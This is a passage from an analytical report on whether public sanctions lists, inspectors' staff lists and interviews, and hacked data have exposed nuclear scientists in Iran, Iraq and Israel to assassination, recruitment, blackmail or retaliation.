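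The CIA refused in order to protect its own sources, but this also helped protect scientists whose names were secret. As long as governments list only people they can discuss openly, the lists tend to leave out the people whom publication would endanger most. That protection disappears when a government publishes its intelligence, as the United States later did with the staff of SPND.

### Counting the overlap

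Two of the 22 nuclear scientists and managers on the UN list, Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani, were victims of attacks. None of the other 20 is in the table of victims. The proportion was no lower among the list's twelve military officers, at least two of whom were killed, not counting any who died in the wars of 2025 and 2026. The United States killed Qasem Soleimani, head of the Revolutionary Guards' Qods Force, in January 2020, and Israel killed Mohammad Reza Zahedi, once commander of the Guards' ground forces, in April 2024.

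Counting from the victims gives a similar result. The Council had listed two of the 21 scientists in the table of attacks. This count excludes Hosseinpour, whose death is disputed, and the people killed in June 2025 who had no known link to weapons work. The Council had never listed Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari, Rezaeinejad, Ahmadi Roshan, ten of the eleven men on Israel's list of June 2025, or any of the five scientists killed in early 2026.

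American sanctions overlap much more with the killings. The United States had designated seven of the eleven men Israel named in June 2025, according to biographies compiled by the Institute for Science and International Security. Designation, the American term for a sanctions listing, blocks a person's assets in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with them.

| Scientist | US designation | Reason or role given |
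|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Davani | December 2012 | Work on uranium enrichment at the AEOI |
| Asgari | March 2019 | Head of research and technology at SPND; detonator projects under AMAD |
| Motalebizadeh | March 2019 | Former head of SPND's Shahid Karimi Group; adviser to Fakhrizadeh |
| Hashemitabar | March 2019 | Pulse power research at SPND's Shahid Chamran Group |
| Tehranchi | 2019 | Supervisor in AMAD, in charge of diagnostics |
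| Borji | 2019 | Explosives and metals expert for the Shahid Karimi Group |
| Seddighi Saber | May 2025 | Head of the Shahid Karimi Group |
| Bakouei, Minouchehr, Zolfaghari, Feghhi | None recorded | |

The American entries are more revealing than the UN's. The UN list shows that someone managed a plant or worked at the defence ministry, while the American statements of 2019 identified particular men as weapons specialists and often gave the unit they worked in. That information would have been a large gain for an adversary without spies in Iran.

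Israel probably gained little from the American list, because it already had evidence from the AMAD archive on four of the five men designated in 2019. Washington may well have used the same papers, in which case the information came from Israel. Israel also selected four men with no recorded US designation, so it cannot have relied on the American list alone.

Designation did not always lead to an attack either. The US Treasury identified Ruhollah Ghaderi Barmi as head of another SPND group, which was involved in attempts to buy X-ray equipment abroad, but he was not among the eleven. The Security Council listed Mohammad Eslami in 2008 as head of a defence research institute. He now runs the AEOI and was giving interviews in November 2026.

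### Why overlap does not show cause

Governments sanction people they think matter to a weapons programme, and attackers choose targets for the same reason, so the two groups would overlap even if no attacker had ever read a sanctions list. The American list overlaps more with the people attacked because the US government looked for weapons specialists, whereas the UN list consists mostly of officers and managers of openly declared plants.

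The best comparison would be between listed and unlisted scientists who were equally important and equally easy to reach. Four men come close to allowing this comparison. Fakhrizadeh, Abbasi-Davani, Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari helped write a national plan for nuclear development in the 1990s, and the Institute describes all four as later leaders of AMAD. The Council listed Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani in 2007 but never listed the other two. Attackers killed Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari in 2010. Fakhrizadeh lived until 2020 and Abbasi-Davani until 2025.

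Four cases are too few to show that listing protected anyone, and Abbasi-Davani, who was listed, survived a bomb on the day Shahriari died. But if the attackers had used the list to choose targets, they would more likely have reached the listed men first. Listing may also have prompted Iran to guard these men better, which would have offset some of the danger of being named.

A rougher comparison uses the 400 scientists in Israel's files when its review began in late 2024. It assumes that these included all 21 nuclear scientists and managers who had once been on the UN list and had not already died in an attack, as Fakhrizadeh had. On that assumption, Israel's June 2025 list contained one of the 21 (about 5 percent) and ten of the other 379 (under 3 percent). The difference depends entirely on that one person, Abbasi-Davani, whose career would have attracted attention without a UN listing.

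In Iran, the timing of one case suggests a possible link between a sanctions designation and an attack. The United States designated Seddighi Saber in May 2025, and Israel bombed his home the following month. The designation said he held a current post at SPND, which made him look more important than the German press report of 2012 had. But Israel's review was already months old, and its intelligence on SPND probably didn't depend on a press statement. The designation might have confirmed a choice Israel had already made, but no published account of the planning mentions the designation.

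The other intervals are much longer. Abbasi-Davani had been on the UN list for more than three and a half years when the bomb wounded him in 2010. The United States designated him two years after that attack, on 13 December 2012, so its designation cannot have contributed to the bombing. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Nuclear Proliferation Networks* records that Washington sanctioned seven companies and five individuals that day.

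### The case against public naming

Iran says that a listing marks a person for death, but it did not make this argument when the first names appeared. On the day the Council adopted Resolution 1737, Iran's representative complained of an unlawful demand and of the Council's silence about Israel, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). Three months later, the foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, called the next resolution unnecessary and unjustifiable, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007). Neither summary includes a warning about the safety of the people named. The killings had barely begun, so Iran may not have seen the danger yet.

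The part of the argument about information is weak for a well-informed attacker like Israel. It is stronger for a poorly informed group, or for a foreign recruiter who wants a short list of people with grievances and frozen bank accounts. A list also shows connections between people, so someone who had heard only of Fakhrizadeh could learn from the UN list that Abbasi-Davani worked closely with him.

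Iran could also argue that listing a scientist makes killing him more acceptable. When the Council acts under Chapter VII against a named physicist, it tells the world that his work endangers international peace, and a government that kills him may expect less criticism. This would count towards marginal exposure, since it could change what an adversary does without giving it new information. The argument is hard to test, but Israel does not seem to have needed a listing. It openly announced the killings of June 2025, when none of the eleven men was on the UN list and only one had ever been.

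The lists are also corrected slowly. An entry can remain after a scientist leaves the job that led to it, and in two cases the entry stayed on the list after the scientist died. An attacker might still mistake a metallurgist who left a weapons project ten years ago for a current member.

### The case for it

Supporters of targeted sanctions want to penalise the people responsible for a programme instead of a whole population. China's representative made a related point in the debate on Resolution 1747, arguing that the measures should not harm the Iranian people. Naming individuals is one way to target sanctions, and it also gives scientists a personal reason to refuse weapons work. However, a list drawn up from search results punishes scientists more for being easy to find than for their responsibility for the programme.

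Sanctions lists have to name people because a bank cannot freeze an account without knowing whose it is, and a list sent to every bank in the world cannot be kept secret. Birth dates and passport numbers help banks freeze the right accounts. The entry for the air force commander Hosein Salimi has nine alternative spellings, and several of the scientists have common names and no listed date of birth. Removing the personal details would make the scientists slightly harder to identify, but more people who share their names would have to explain to a bank that they are not the person listed.

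Publication also allows people to challenge a listing. Under Resolution 1730 of 2006, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*, the UN set up an office to receive requests for removal. People need to know the reasons for their listing to contest it, but publishing those reasons can reveal a scientist's role to an adversary. One solution would be to publish the name and give the reasons only to the person listed, but banks, courts and journalists would then find it harder to spot mistakes.

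Iranians have a weaker right to seek removal than some others on sanctions lists. According to the United Nations, the Council created an independent ombudsperson for people on the al-Qaida and Taliban list, but not for those on the Iran list. Requests from people on the Iran list go back to the committee that manages it.

These arguments justify listing some people better than others. A freeze can seriously obstruct a procurement manager or a banker who moves money abroad if it comes as a surprise. In 2006 it did not, because the press had already published the draft resolution containing the names, for example in DefenceTalk's *List of Iranian entities or individuals that could face UN sanctions*. A laboratory scientist who is paid in Tehran and has no foreign account loses little beyond the chance to travel. Publicly listing that scientist therefore has little benefit, and even a slight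 increase in danger could outweigh it.

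## Iraq's compulsory lists of scientists and the interviews that followed

The Security Council published its sanctions lists. It also made Iraq give inspectors the names of hundreds of scientists, which the inspectors kept in their own files and used to choose people to question. In 1991, twenty years before Soltanieh complained on Iran's behalf, Iraqi officials were accusing inspectors of endangering the staff whose details they collected.

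### The files in the car park

In September 1991 David Kay, an American on the IAEA's staff, led the agency's sixth inspection team into Iraq. Early on 23 September the team entered a building in Baghdad and found records of nuclear weapons work. Iraqi officials blocked the exit, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Issues Statement Following Consultations on Iraqi Nuclear Weapons Inspection Question* (1991). The next day the inspectors went unannounced to a records office near their hotel, loaded its papers into their cars and refused to leave without them. Iraq held the team in the car park for three days according to the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*, or four according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

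Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, said the papers contained personnel files showing who the key scientists were and how many people the nuclear programme employed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*. He wanted to use the files to understand how the organisation fitted together. Iraq's own complaint supports his account. A catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991) records a protest that the team had photocopied the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. The two sides disagreed about almost everything else that week, so there is little reason to doubt that the files existed and that inspectors had them.

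A week later, Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, wrote a letter that was circulated in Spanish as the UN Security Council's *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991). He alleged that Kay had insisted on information about employees' private and family lives and on the names of people who had written technical reports. Hussein called this a violation of human rights and claimed that its purpose was to start a campaign of terror against the staff and their families and put their lives at risk. He also alleged that inspectors had photographed the number plates of employees' cars and a researcher's letters to a foreign journal.

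The letter is unreliable on some points. It suggests that the team had planted incriminating documents, although Iraq did have the weapons programme they described. But if the complaint about number plates is true, the inspectors collected a means of finding people outside work, which a staff list would not have given them. Iraq repeated the allegation in December, when it protested against an award that the IAEA had given Kay, and added that inspectors had filmed employees' faces in close-up. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, replied that Kay had met the criteria for the award. His reply, printed with the complaint in the IAEA's *Letter of 5 December 1991 to the Director General* (1992), does not mention the files.

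Iraq had some reason to fear for its scientists. In 1980 an unknown attacker killed Yahya El-Mashad, an Egyptian engineer working for its nuclear programme, in a Paris hotel. This was eleven years before Kay's team gained access to Iraqi files, so the killer must have found him another way.

### What reached Washington

The evidence that information from the 1991 inspection reached a foreign government is stronger than the evidence for anything Iran has alleged. According to the Los Angeles Times, the team reported its findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone while Iraq was still holding the team, and the United Nations later apologised. According to Hussein's letter, Ekeus admitted that Washington had received important information about the documents before the UN did.

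Kay described the arrangement openly in an oral history, Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). Before and after missions, he took his teams to an American and British facility in Bahrain, where intelligence officers briefed them and asked what they had found. He said he went on Ekeus's instructions. Intelligence services with little access to Iraq had a distorted picture of it, and Kay wanted them to correct their mistakes before they briefed him again. The inspectors' findings therefore went to national governments as well as the UN.

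Nobody has shown that the personnel files took the same route. Kay doesn't mention them in the interview, and the reports he describes concern equipment, sites and the progress of the inspection. But an American intelligence service that wanted the names would hardly have needed to steal them. Kay also described the UN's classified material as "about as insecure as being published in the Washington Times".

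The Iraqi case comes close to proving the second premise of Iran's argument, that a potential adversary obtained what the inspectors had collected. It offers little support for the fourth, that the information contributed to an attack, because no known killing of an Iraqi scientist in the 1990s is connected to the files.

### The right to names

Inspectors in the 1990s found that scientists could be more useful sources than documents. On Kay's early missions, Iraqi scientists who spoke excellent English became absorbed in technical conversations and let important facts slip. Late one night Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the nuclear weapons programme, explained how Iraq would have made a bomb if it had wanted one, and gave details that Kay thought only someone who had done the work could know. Iraq then began to insist that its scientists speak Arabic and that its own officials translate. Demetrius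 Perricos, another IAEA inspector, recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that one senior scientist had been told to reveal nothing. Inspectors needed many discussions to find out where Iraq had hidden its spent reactor fuel.

The UN Security Council tried to remove these obstacles with Resolution 1441 in November 2002. The resolution required the Iraqi government to provide staff lists and allow private interviews and interviews abroad, but it did not oblige scientists to answer questions or to be interviewed without a witness.

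While the United States was threatening war, any failure by Iraq to cooperate could contribute to a further material breach. If a chemist asked for an official to sit beside him during an interview, perhaps to protect himself, his request could be used as evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

### Five hundred names

Blix, by then the head of UNMOVIC, asked for the list in a letter to General Al-Saadi on 12 December 2002. Five days later Blix's spokesman in Baghdad, Hiro Ueki, said that the list should include people from the top of the programmes down to scientists and engineers, according to Dawn. This was narrower than the resolution, which set no minimum rank. An earlier estimate, also reported by Dawn, was that the list might contain thousands of names, including those of perhaps 100 scientists Washington most wanted to question.

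On 28 December, Iraq delivered a list of over 500 names from its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, according to a joint statement by the two inspection bodies (IAEA, 2002). CBS News' *Iraq Gives UN List Of Scientists* reported that UN staff in Baghdad had begun to translate it from Arabic and that copies had gone to New York and Vienna. So within a day the names were in UN offices in all three cities, as well as in any files Iraq had kept.

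The list of 500 names was short for a country with Iraq's history. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the nuclear programme alone had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Even if all 500 people had been scientists from that programme, the list would have covered only about 7 percent of its scientists. Blix told reporters in Baghdad on 9 February 2003 that UNMOVIC had not been satisfied with the list and that Iraq had promised to add to it (Blix 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, a page that collects his statements from those months). The two sides were still discussing which categories of staff the list should include.

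On 12 February Iraq sent UNMOVIC a further list, naming 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in the summer of 1991. Iraq claimed to have destroyed the weapons without keeping adequate records, so these people were potential witnesses in its defence. Blix welcomed the names, but when Iraq later supplied more, he told the Council that if Iraq could still say who had been present, it must surely also have records of how much they destroyed.

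The IAEA was happier with what it received. According to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq gave it an updated list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, which the agency said covered the great majority of essential people. This list would have been far more useful to an adversary than the first, because it picked out the important staff from thousands of others and gave each person's current workplace.

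How much these lists added to the scientists' exposure is harder to judge. UNMOVIC already had names in its records, including those of people it wanted to interview, and the United States had names of its own. For a well-informed intelligence service, the old staff lists would probably have been most useful for updating people's jobs and confirming who mattered. A militia or criminal gang could have learned nearly everything from them, if it had ever obtained a copy.

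### Seventeen interviews and fourteen more

Inspectors first requested a private interview on 24 December. CBS News reported that neither of the first two scientists they questioned would speak in private. The second interview showed that an inspecting body can do a lot of damage without leaking anything.

On 27 December the IAEA questioned Kathem Mujbel, a metallurgist at a state company. The UN's spokesman announced that day that Mujbel had given details of a military programme which had "attracted considerable attention as a possible prelude to a clandestine nuclear program". The next morning Mujbel strongly denied this to reporters and said he had never worked on any banned project. The spokesman then issued a clarification saying that the IAEA had known Mujbel played no part in the old nuclear programme, and that the earlier statement had meant only that the subject, imported aluminium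 tubes, had attracted attention.

The clarification named Mujbel again. His refusal to be interviewed in private could not protect him, because the danger came from a press statement issued afterwards. For a day, he had seemed to give Iraq's enemies a reason to start the war his government was trying to avert. Later bulletins were more careful. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*, for example, refers only to a senior scientist, a missile expert and a chemical engineer. That kept their names from the public but not from the Iraqi authorities, who had agreed to encourage people to accept the inspectors' requests.

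By some time after mid-January, UNMOVIC had asked 13 people for private interviews and held none, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. One of them arrived at the hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on keeping him as a witness. Three people who had refused changed their minds just before Blix's visit to Baghdad on 8 February, but no one else agreed until the end of the month.

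| Date | Body | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2002 | IAEA | 2 | Both interviewed, neither in private |
| After 16 January 2003 | UNMOVIC | 13 | No private interviews |
| 14 February 2003 | UNMOVIC | Not stated | 3 private, untaped interviews |
| 7 March 2003 | UNMOVIC | 38 | 10 private, untaped interviews |
| Withdrawal on 18 March 2003 | UNMOVIC | Not stated | 14 private interviews |
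| Whole period | IAEA | 17 interviewed | 2 in private and untaped |

The figure of 14 comes from a report for the US Congress, Squassoni (2003), *Iraq*, which counts five private UNMOVIC interviews in February and nine in March. This is consistent with Blix's total of ten on 7 March if four more took place before the inspectors left. Seven of the first ten took place in a single week, as American forces gathered on Iraq's borders. Blix later told the Council that he would have attributed Iraq's growing helpfulness to a feeling that time was running out.

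The IAEA's results were probably better than UNMOVIC's, although they look worse in the table. Its interviewees first demanded an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if they could have a tape of the conversation, and finally two agreed to be interviewed with neither. Squassoni reports that the agency held more than nine private interviews in February alone, mostly with people from the centrifuge programme. That is possible only if "private" includes taped conversations, whereas UNMOVIC counted an interview as successful only when there was no third party and no recorder.

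The two bodies had together sought out about 55 people by early March. Some of them may not have been on Iraq's lists, and some may have spoken to both bodies. At least 400 people on the December list therefore faced whatever risk came with being on it but were never asked for a formal interview.

### Why a tape protects the scientist and spoils the evidence

A chemist who spends three hours alone with two inspectors cannot prove to his own security service that he told them nothing, even if that is true. A tape would give him that proof, since he could hand it over that evening. But he knows his government will hear it, so he will say nothing on it that might get him arrested, and the inspectors know this too.

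Iraqis had good reason to be afraid. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995 and revealed much about the weapons programmes; the regime lured him back and killed him. According to Salon (1998), Iraq arrested Nassir Hindawi, whom The New York Times called the father of Iraq's germ weapons programme, as he tried to flee the country in 1998. Kay had heard that Iraq shot an army officer in 1991 the day after he let inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw lorries carrying away uranium enrichment equipment. Kay believed the story but told it as hearsay.

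Each interview request singled out a scientist to Iraq's security service, and anyone who accepted after others had refused drew its attention again. Scientists with nothing to reveal had the same reason to insist on a witness as those with secrets. Refusing a private interview was therefore weak evidence of guilt, although many people outside Iraq took it as a sign of something to hide.

Blix believed that interviews with no third party and no tape would be the most credible, and he found the three held in early February informative. But the IAEA reported that most of its interviews had significantly helped it to understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities, even though only two of its 17 interviewees spoke under both conditions. This may be because nuclear inspectors were often asking technical questions, such as what a factory was making or why an engineer had specified a certain size of tube,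 and could compare the answers with documents and machinery. A tape matters far less when inspectors can check a statement elsewhere than when they have to judge whether a witness is telling the truth about an event that left no trace, such as pouring anthrax into the ground in 1991.

After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Many of the scientists who had said so in front of an official must have been telling the truth. Their evidence had still been nearly worthless, because fear of the regime would have led them to say the same thing even if it were false.

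### Interviews abroad and American visas

The Council sought to address this problem by taking scientists out of the country. By the end of December, Iraq had agreed to let them leave if they chose to, but neither inspection body interviewed anyone abroad. Blix told the Council on 7 March that he intended to ask for such interviews shortly. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the IAEA as saying that it had settled the practical terms before inspections stopped. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

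Paperwork was only part of the delay. UNMOVIC had no experience of looking after defectors and no country in which to settle them. Blix said it was not the UN's role to entice people to defect or to abduct them. Scientists who returned home after a week of questioning in Cyprus would have been in more trouble than those who stayed in Baghdad, and staying abroad would have meant leaving behind any relatives who had not travelled with them. David Albright, a former inspector, told Dawn that there was a lot to think about "just in terms of procedure", including whether to interview everyone in a blitz.

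Some Americans thought the inspectors needed something better to offer scientists. Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy head, argued that with 100 green cards (US permanent residence permits), UNSCOM "could have quickly accounted for the weapons programs". A Senate bill, the Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003, would have offered permanent residence to scientists, engineers and technicians from the weapons programmes who gave the United States reliable information, and to their families. The Senate passed it as the war began, but it never became law.

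A visa would have removed much of the reason to stay silent, at least for a scientist who could bring out everyone he cared about. It would also have given him a reason to invent things, since describing a hidden laboratory might get his children to America and he had little to trade if he said the weapons no longer existed. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, had already made up a story about mobile germ weapons laboratories, which the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented to the Council in February 2003. UNMOVIC looked for such vehicles and found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment.

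The visas would also have created an exposure problem. The United States offered them on the condition that applicants provide information useful to it, so Baghdad could have suspected any scientist who left for an interview of applying for one. Anyone who went abroad and returned would have found it even harder to prove that he had kept quiet.

### After the invasion

In April 2003 Blix expected that Iraqis who knew about the old programmes would now be more willing to talk. Some were, but American forces began by detaining the best-known figures. Al-Saadi surrendered on 12 April, still insisting that Iraq had no banned weapons. American forces soon also held General Amer Rashid, who had led Iraq's last search for missing documents, and General Hossam Mohammed Amin, the chief liaison officer with the inspectors. They held two biologists, Rihab Taha and Huda Ammash, without trial until December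 2005. Mohammed Munim al-Izmerly, a chemist, died in American custody in early 2004, and an autopsy arranged by his family attributed his death to a blow to the head.

Al-Saadi, Rashid, Amin and Ammash were all on the American military's own most-wanted list of 55 people, which it printed on playing cards. Al-Saadi and Amin had also spent months on television as the public faces of Iraq's dealings with inspectors. Their detentions are therefore not evidence that the UN's lists were used to identify them.

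David Kay was the one clear link between the inspections and the search for scientists after the war. He had led the team that seized the personnel files in 1991, and he knew many of the senior scientists by sight. After the invasion, he became the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led organisation that searched for weapons. Confidentiality rules cannot make an inspector forget the people he has met. Kay's knowledge probably helped American officials find people to question, and there is no sign that it got anyone killed.

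Other scientists reached agreements with the Americans. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, gave them documents and parts he had buried in his Baghdad garden in the early 1990s, and moved to the United States with his family in 2003. Jaffar left for the United Arab Emirates. At the end of 2003 the State Department announced a programme to employ former weapons scientists on civilian projects, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other governments.

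A few attacks can be tied to a scientist's weapons knowledge. Kay said in October 2003 that gunmen had shot two Iraqi scientists who had been talking to his group, killing one of them. This is the closest Iraqi case to the danger that Iran describes, since the victims seem to have been shot for speaking to investigators. But those investigators worked for the occupying powers, not the UN, and neighbours or colleagues could have noticed the contact, so the attackers would not have needed a list.

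Much larger numbers have circulated since. From 2005 onwards, a claim spread that Mossad had killed at least 350 Iraqi scientists and more than 200 professors. The cited source is a State Department report to the president that has never appeared in public. In some versions, the dead are weapons scientists whose names inspectors had collected.

These claims refer to real murders. Gunmen killed several hundred Iraqi academics in the years after the invasion, and campaigners have compiled lists of victims with names, dates and universities. The dead included doctors, lawyers, historians and teachers of literature as well as physicists and engineers. Sectarian militias, kidnappers and people with grudges against members of the old ruling party all had motives, and the Iraqi authorities seldom identified the killers. The murders show that educated Iraqis were in great danger, but they are weak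 evidence of a single campaign, and even weaker evidence that such a campaign relied on an inspectorate's files.

Some of the people on the lists would have been killed even if nobody had singled them out. By conservative counts, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently between 2003 and 2011, out of a population of about 27 million. At that average rate, about two of the 500 people on the December 2002 list would have been killed, and about 100 of the 27,000 people who Davis and Kay thought had worked on the nuclear programme. The expected numbers would probably be higher, because many of these people lived in Baghdad, where the violence was worst, and had served the old government.

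The proper test would compare the death rate of people on the list with that of colleagues Iraq left off it. Outsiders cannot do this, because the list is not public and UNMOVIC's archive is sealed. No public evidence traces any killing to the lists of 1991, 2002 or 2003, but nobody outside the UN has been able to look for a pattern.

If a killer did use one of these lists, it may have come from looted offices rather than from the inspectors. Blix told the Council that looters went through every floor of the UN's Baghdad headquarters in April 2003 and took much of UNMOVIC's equipment and office material. The inspectors had moved some sensitive equipment to Cyprus before they left, but Blix did not say whether any papers were missing. Looters also stripped Iraqi ministries that month, and the government had presumably kept copies of the lists it wrote.

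## Recruitment, pressure and retaliation against named scientists

An adversary who learns a weapons scientist's name may prefer recruiting or blackmailing the scientist to killing them, since a living scientist can supply information for years. The scientist's own government may also punish anyone it suspects of talking to foreigners, which is why so many Iraqi interviewees insisted on a witness or a tape recording. Recruitment, blackmail and retaliation depend on different information than assassination does, and inspectors are more likely to have recorded that information.

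### What recruiters and blackmailers need to know

A killer has to know where the target will be and when. A recruiter first needs to know what a scientist does, to judge whether an approach is worth the risk, and then looks for a reason the scientist might agree, such as debt or a stalled career, and a safe place to meet, often during a trip abroad. A blackmailer needs something the scientist wants to hide or someone the scientist wants to protect. Someone sending a threat from a distance needs only an email address.

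Security services also collect this kind of information about foreigners. Bukharin (2003), in *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership*, describes how Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) studied visitors it suspected of spying. Its officers examined the visitors' biographies and itineraries and watched them secretly, partly to find personal weaknesses, and the FSB encouraged its staff to try to recruit them. It also investigated any Russian whom a suspected spy had approached.

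| Information | Who wants it most | In a personnel declaration? | In an interview note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and speciality | Anyone choosing a target | Usually, in broad terms | Yes, often in detail |
| Grievances | Recruiter | No | Sometimes |
| Foreign travel | Recruiter | No | If inspectors asked about it or met the scientist abroad |
| Contact details | Recruiter, or anyone making threats | Perhaps a workplace | Often |
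| Family | Blackmailer, or the scientist's own government | No | If relatives came up or travelled too |
| A damaging secret | Blackmailer | Only if the job itself is secret | Possibly, including what the scientist said |
| Home and daily routine | Killer | Rarely | Rarely |

A personnel declaration gives a recruiter a list of people to study, but little else. An interview note is more useful, and it can create the secret that a blackmailer needs. If an engineer tells inspectors in private that his laboratory falsified its accounts, anyone who steals the note can threaten to send it to his government. The threat would work even if the inspectors had misunderstood him, as long as his government would believe the note.

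The travel reports sent to the Security Council's sanctions committee would also have helped recruiters, since a listed physicist was easier to approach outside Iran.

### Parastoo and the old server

In November 2012 a previously unknown group calling itself Parastoo (Persian for "the swallow") published contact details for more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. The agency confirmed the theft two days later, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said the data came from an old server that the agency had shut down some time before, and that staff had been working to remove a possible weakness in it even before the hack.

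Parastoo wanted the experts to sign a petition for an IAEA investigation of Dimona, the desert site at the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons programme. It warned that if an accident happened there, people who gave the agency technical help might be considered partners in crime and it would publish the whereabouts of everyone on the list. It also promised to keep the agency's critical information safe unless someone tried "another sip of motorbike & magnet bomb cocktail" (quoted in DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012). A magnetic bomb had killed the Iranian scientist Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012, so Parastoo was probably threatening to release more data if anyone killed another Iranian scientist.

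In Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), Jeffrey Lewis wrote that he did not recognise anyone on the list of people Parastoo had threatened, so he looked up what they did. As far as he could tell, they worked with the agency's Atomic and Molecular Data Unit, which maintains databases of basic physics for fusion research. They had nothing to do with safeguards, nuclear weapons or Israel. Lewis also noted that the IAEA had no authority to conduct the investigation Parastoo demanded.

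The stolen list contained names and email addresses but apparently not roles, so the hackers guessed the roles wrongly. Anyone could probably have found many of the experts' work addresses online. The theft also revealed their connection with the IAEA, which was enough for someone to blame them for a reactor they had never seen.

The case proves that outsiders can steal data about people from an inspecting body, including through equipment no longer in use. Director General Yukiya Amano said the hack had happened several months earlier, so the thieves could have used the data long before the public knew of the theft. The case does not prove that anyone stole an inspector's interview notes or a list of a weapons programme's staff. Amano was confident that the thieves had taken no sensitive safeguards information, but The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information* reported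 that a new statement in Parastoo's name claimed otherwise within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN nuclear agency compromised by anti-Israel hacktivists* reported that the group also boasted of a "total backup" of the server, but a full copy of a server used for physics databases could still contain nothing about weapons.

None of these reports describes an attack on anyone on the list or identifies the people behind Parastoo. The group presented itself as Iranian and took up Iran's complaints, which is weak evidence of a link with the Iranian state.

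### The 189 Israelis and a bouquet of flowers

Iran's government openly exposed scientists in September 2025. Its intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, claimed in a televised presentation that files taken from Israel covered 189 nuclear and military experts. According to Israel Hayom (2025), the files included names, home addresses and professional connections, and revealed the programme's whole management structure. Khatib said they also named American and European scientists. Iran International (2025) reported that the broadcast showed names and identity cards, but Khatib is the only source for the claim that Iran held home addresses for all 189. Israel did not immediately comment.

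If the claim is true, the files exposed these people far more than the UN sanctions list exposed Iran's nuclear scientists, because the list didn't include their addresses. Khatib also said that Iran had given its missile units the coordinates of Israeli sites from the files and had attacked some of those sites during the June war, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. A month earlier, a Revolutionary Guards spokesman had described a database that was used for missile and drone strikes and included information from intelligence operations inside Israel, Ynet reported. Neither man said that Iran had used the files to attack a scientist's home.

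The presentation may also have been meant to help with recruitment. Khatib claimed that Israelis had supplied the material for money or out of hatred for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. He told Netanyahu to look after his own employees' livelihoods, and said many of them were still working for Iran. These claims advertised that Iran paid informants and gave managers at Israeli nuclear sites a reason to distrust their staff. Both effects would have given Khatib reason to make the claims even if hackers had taken the files without inside help.

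Two months later, in late November, a hacking group called Handala made a more personal threat. It claimed to have broken into the car of a senior Israeli nuclear scientist and left a bouquet "heavier than usual". The group named the scientist and posted photographs and video, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers claim they left a heavy bouquet*, but Israel had not confirmed the break-in. In its message, the group asked whether the scientist had heard a faint click on touching the door handle and, in a part quoted by The Jerusalem Post, hinted that money and people were already moving.

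Handala said it had obtained the scientist's personal information by hacking the Soreq Nuclear Research Center, according to Shafaq News' *Iranian hackers target Israeli nuclear scientist’s car* (2025). The alleged source was therefore an employer, not inspectors. Hackers had already released an Israeli nuclear scientist's details in 2024, before Khatib's broadcast, according to a Haaretz report relayed by The Palestine Chronicle.

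Handala's apparent link to Iran's intelligence ministry makes the threat look more serious. The internet security firm DomainTools (2026) concluded with high confidence that Handala is one of several names for a single operation aligned with the ministry, which Khatib headed when he presented the 189. If so, a ministry that had publicly listed scientists was also connected with a group that tried to frighten one of them at close range. However, Handala has an interest in exaggerating, and claims are easy to make. Recorded Future (2026) says the group has claimed a wide range of targets, including Israeli leaders, companies and nuclear facilities.

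The group has also published a list of Israeli technology workers. eSecurity Planet's *Hacktivist Group Handala Publishes List of Israeli Tech Workers* advised employers to warn the people named, encourage stricter privacy settings on professional networking sites, and watch for impersonation using data scraped from the web. Privacy settings would help against lists built from public profiles, but they would not protect a scientist whose employer's personnel files had been exposed.

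### Shahram Amiri's return to Iran

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in 2009 during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. IranWire describes him as a colleague of Fakhrizadeh. In 2010 he claimed in a YouTube video that the CIA had kidnapped him. In a second video, he said he had come to the United States voluntarily to study but desperately missed his son in Tehran, according to a New York Times report quoted by Snopes (2016). Kelkar (2016) reports in *Nuclear scientist in Iran executed for treason* that Amiri later walked into Pakistan's embassy in Washington. On 15 July he was back at Tehran's airport, holding his son in front of the cameras.

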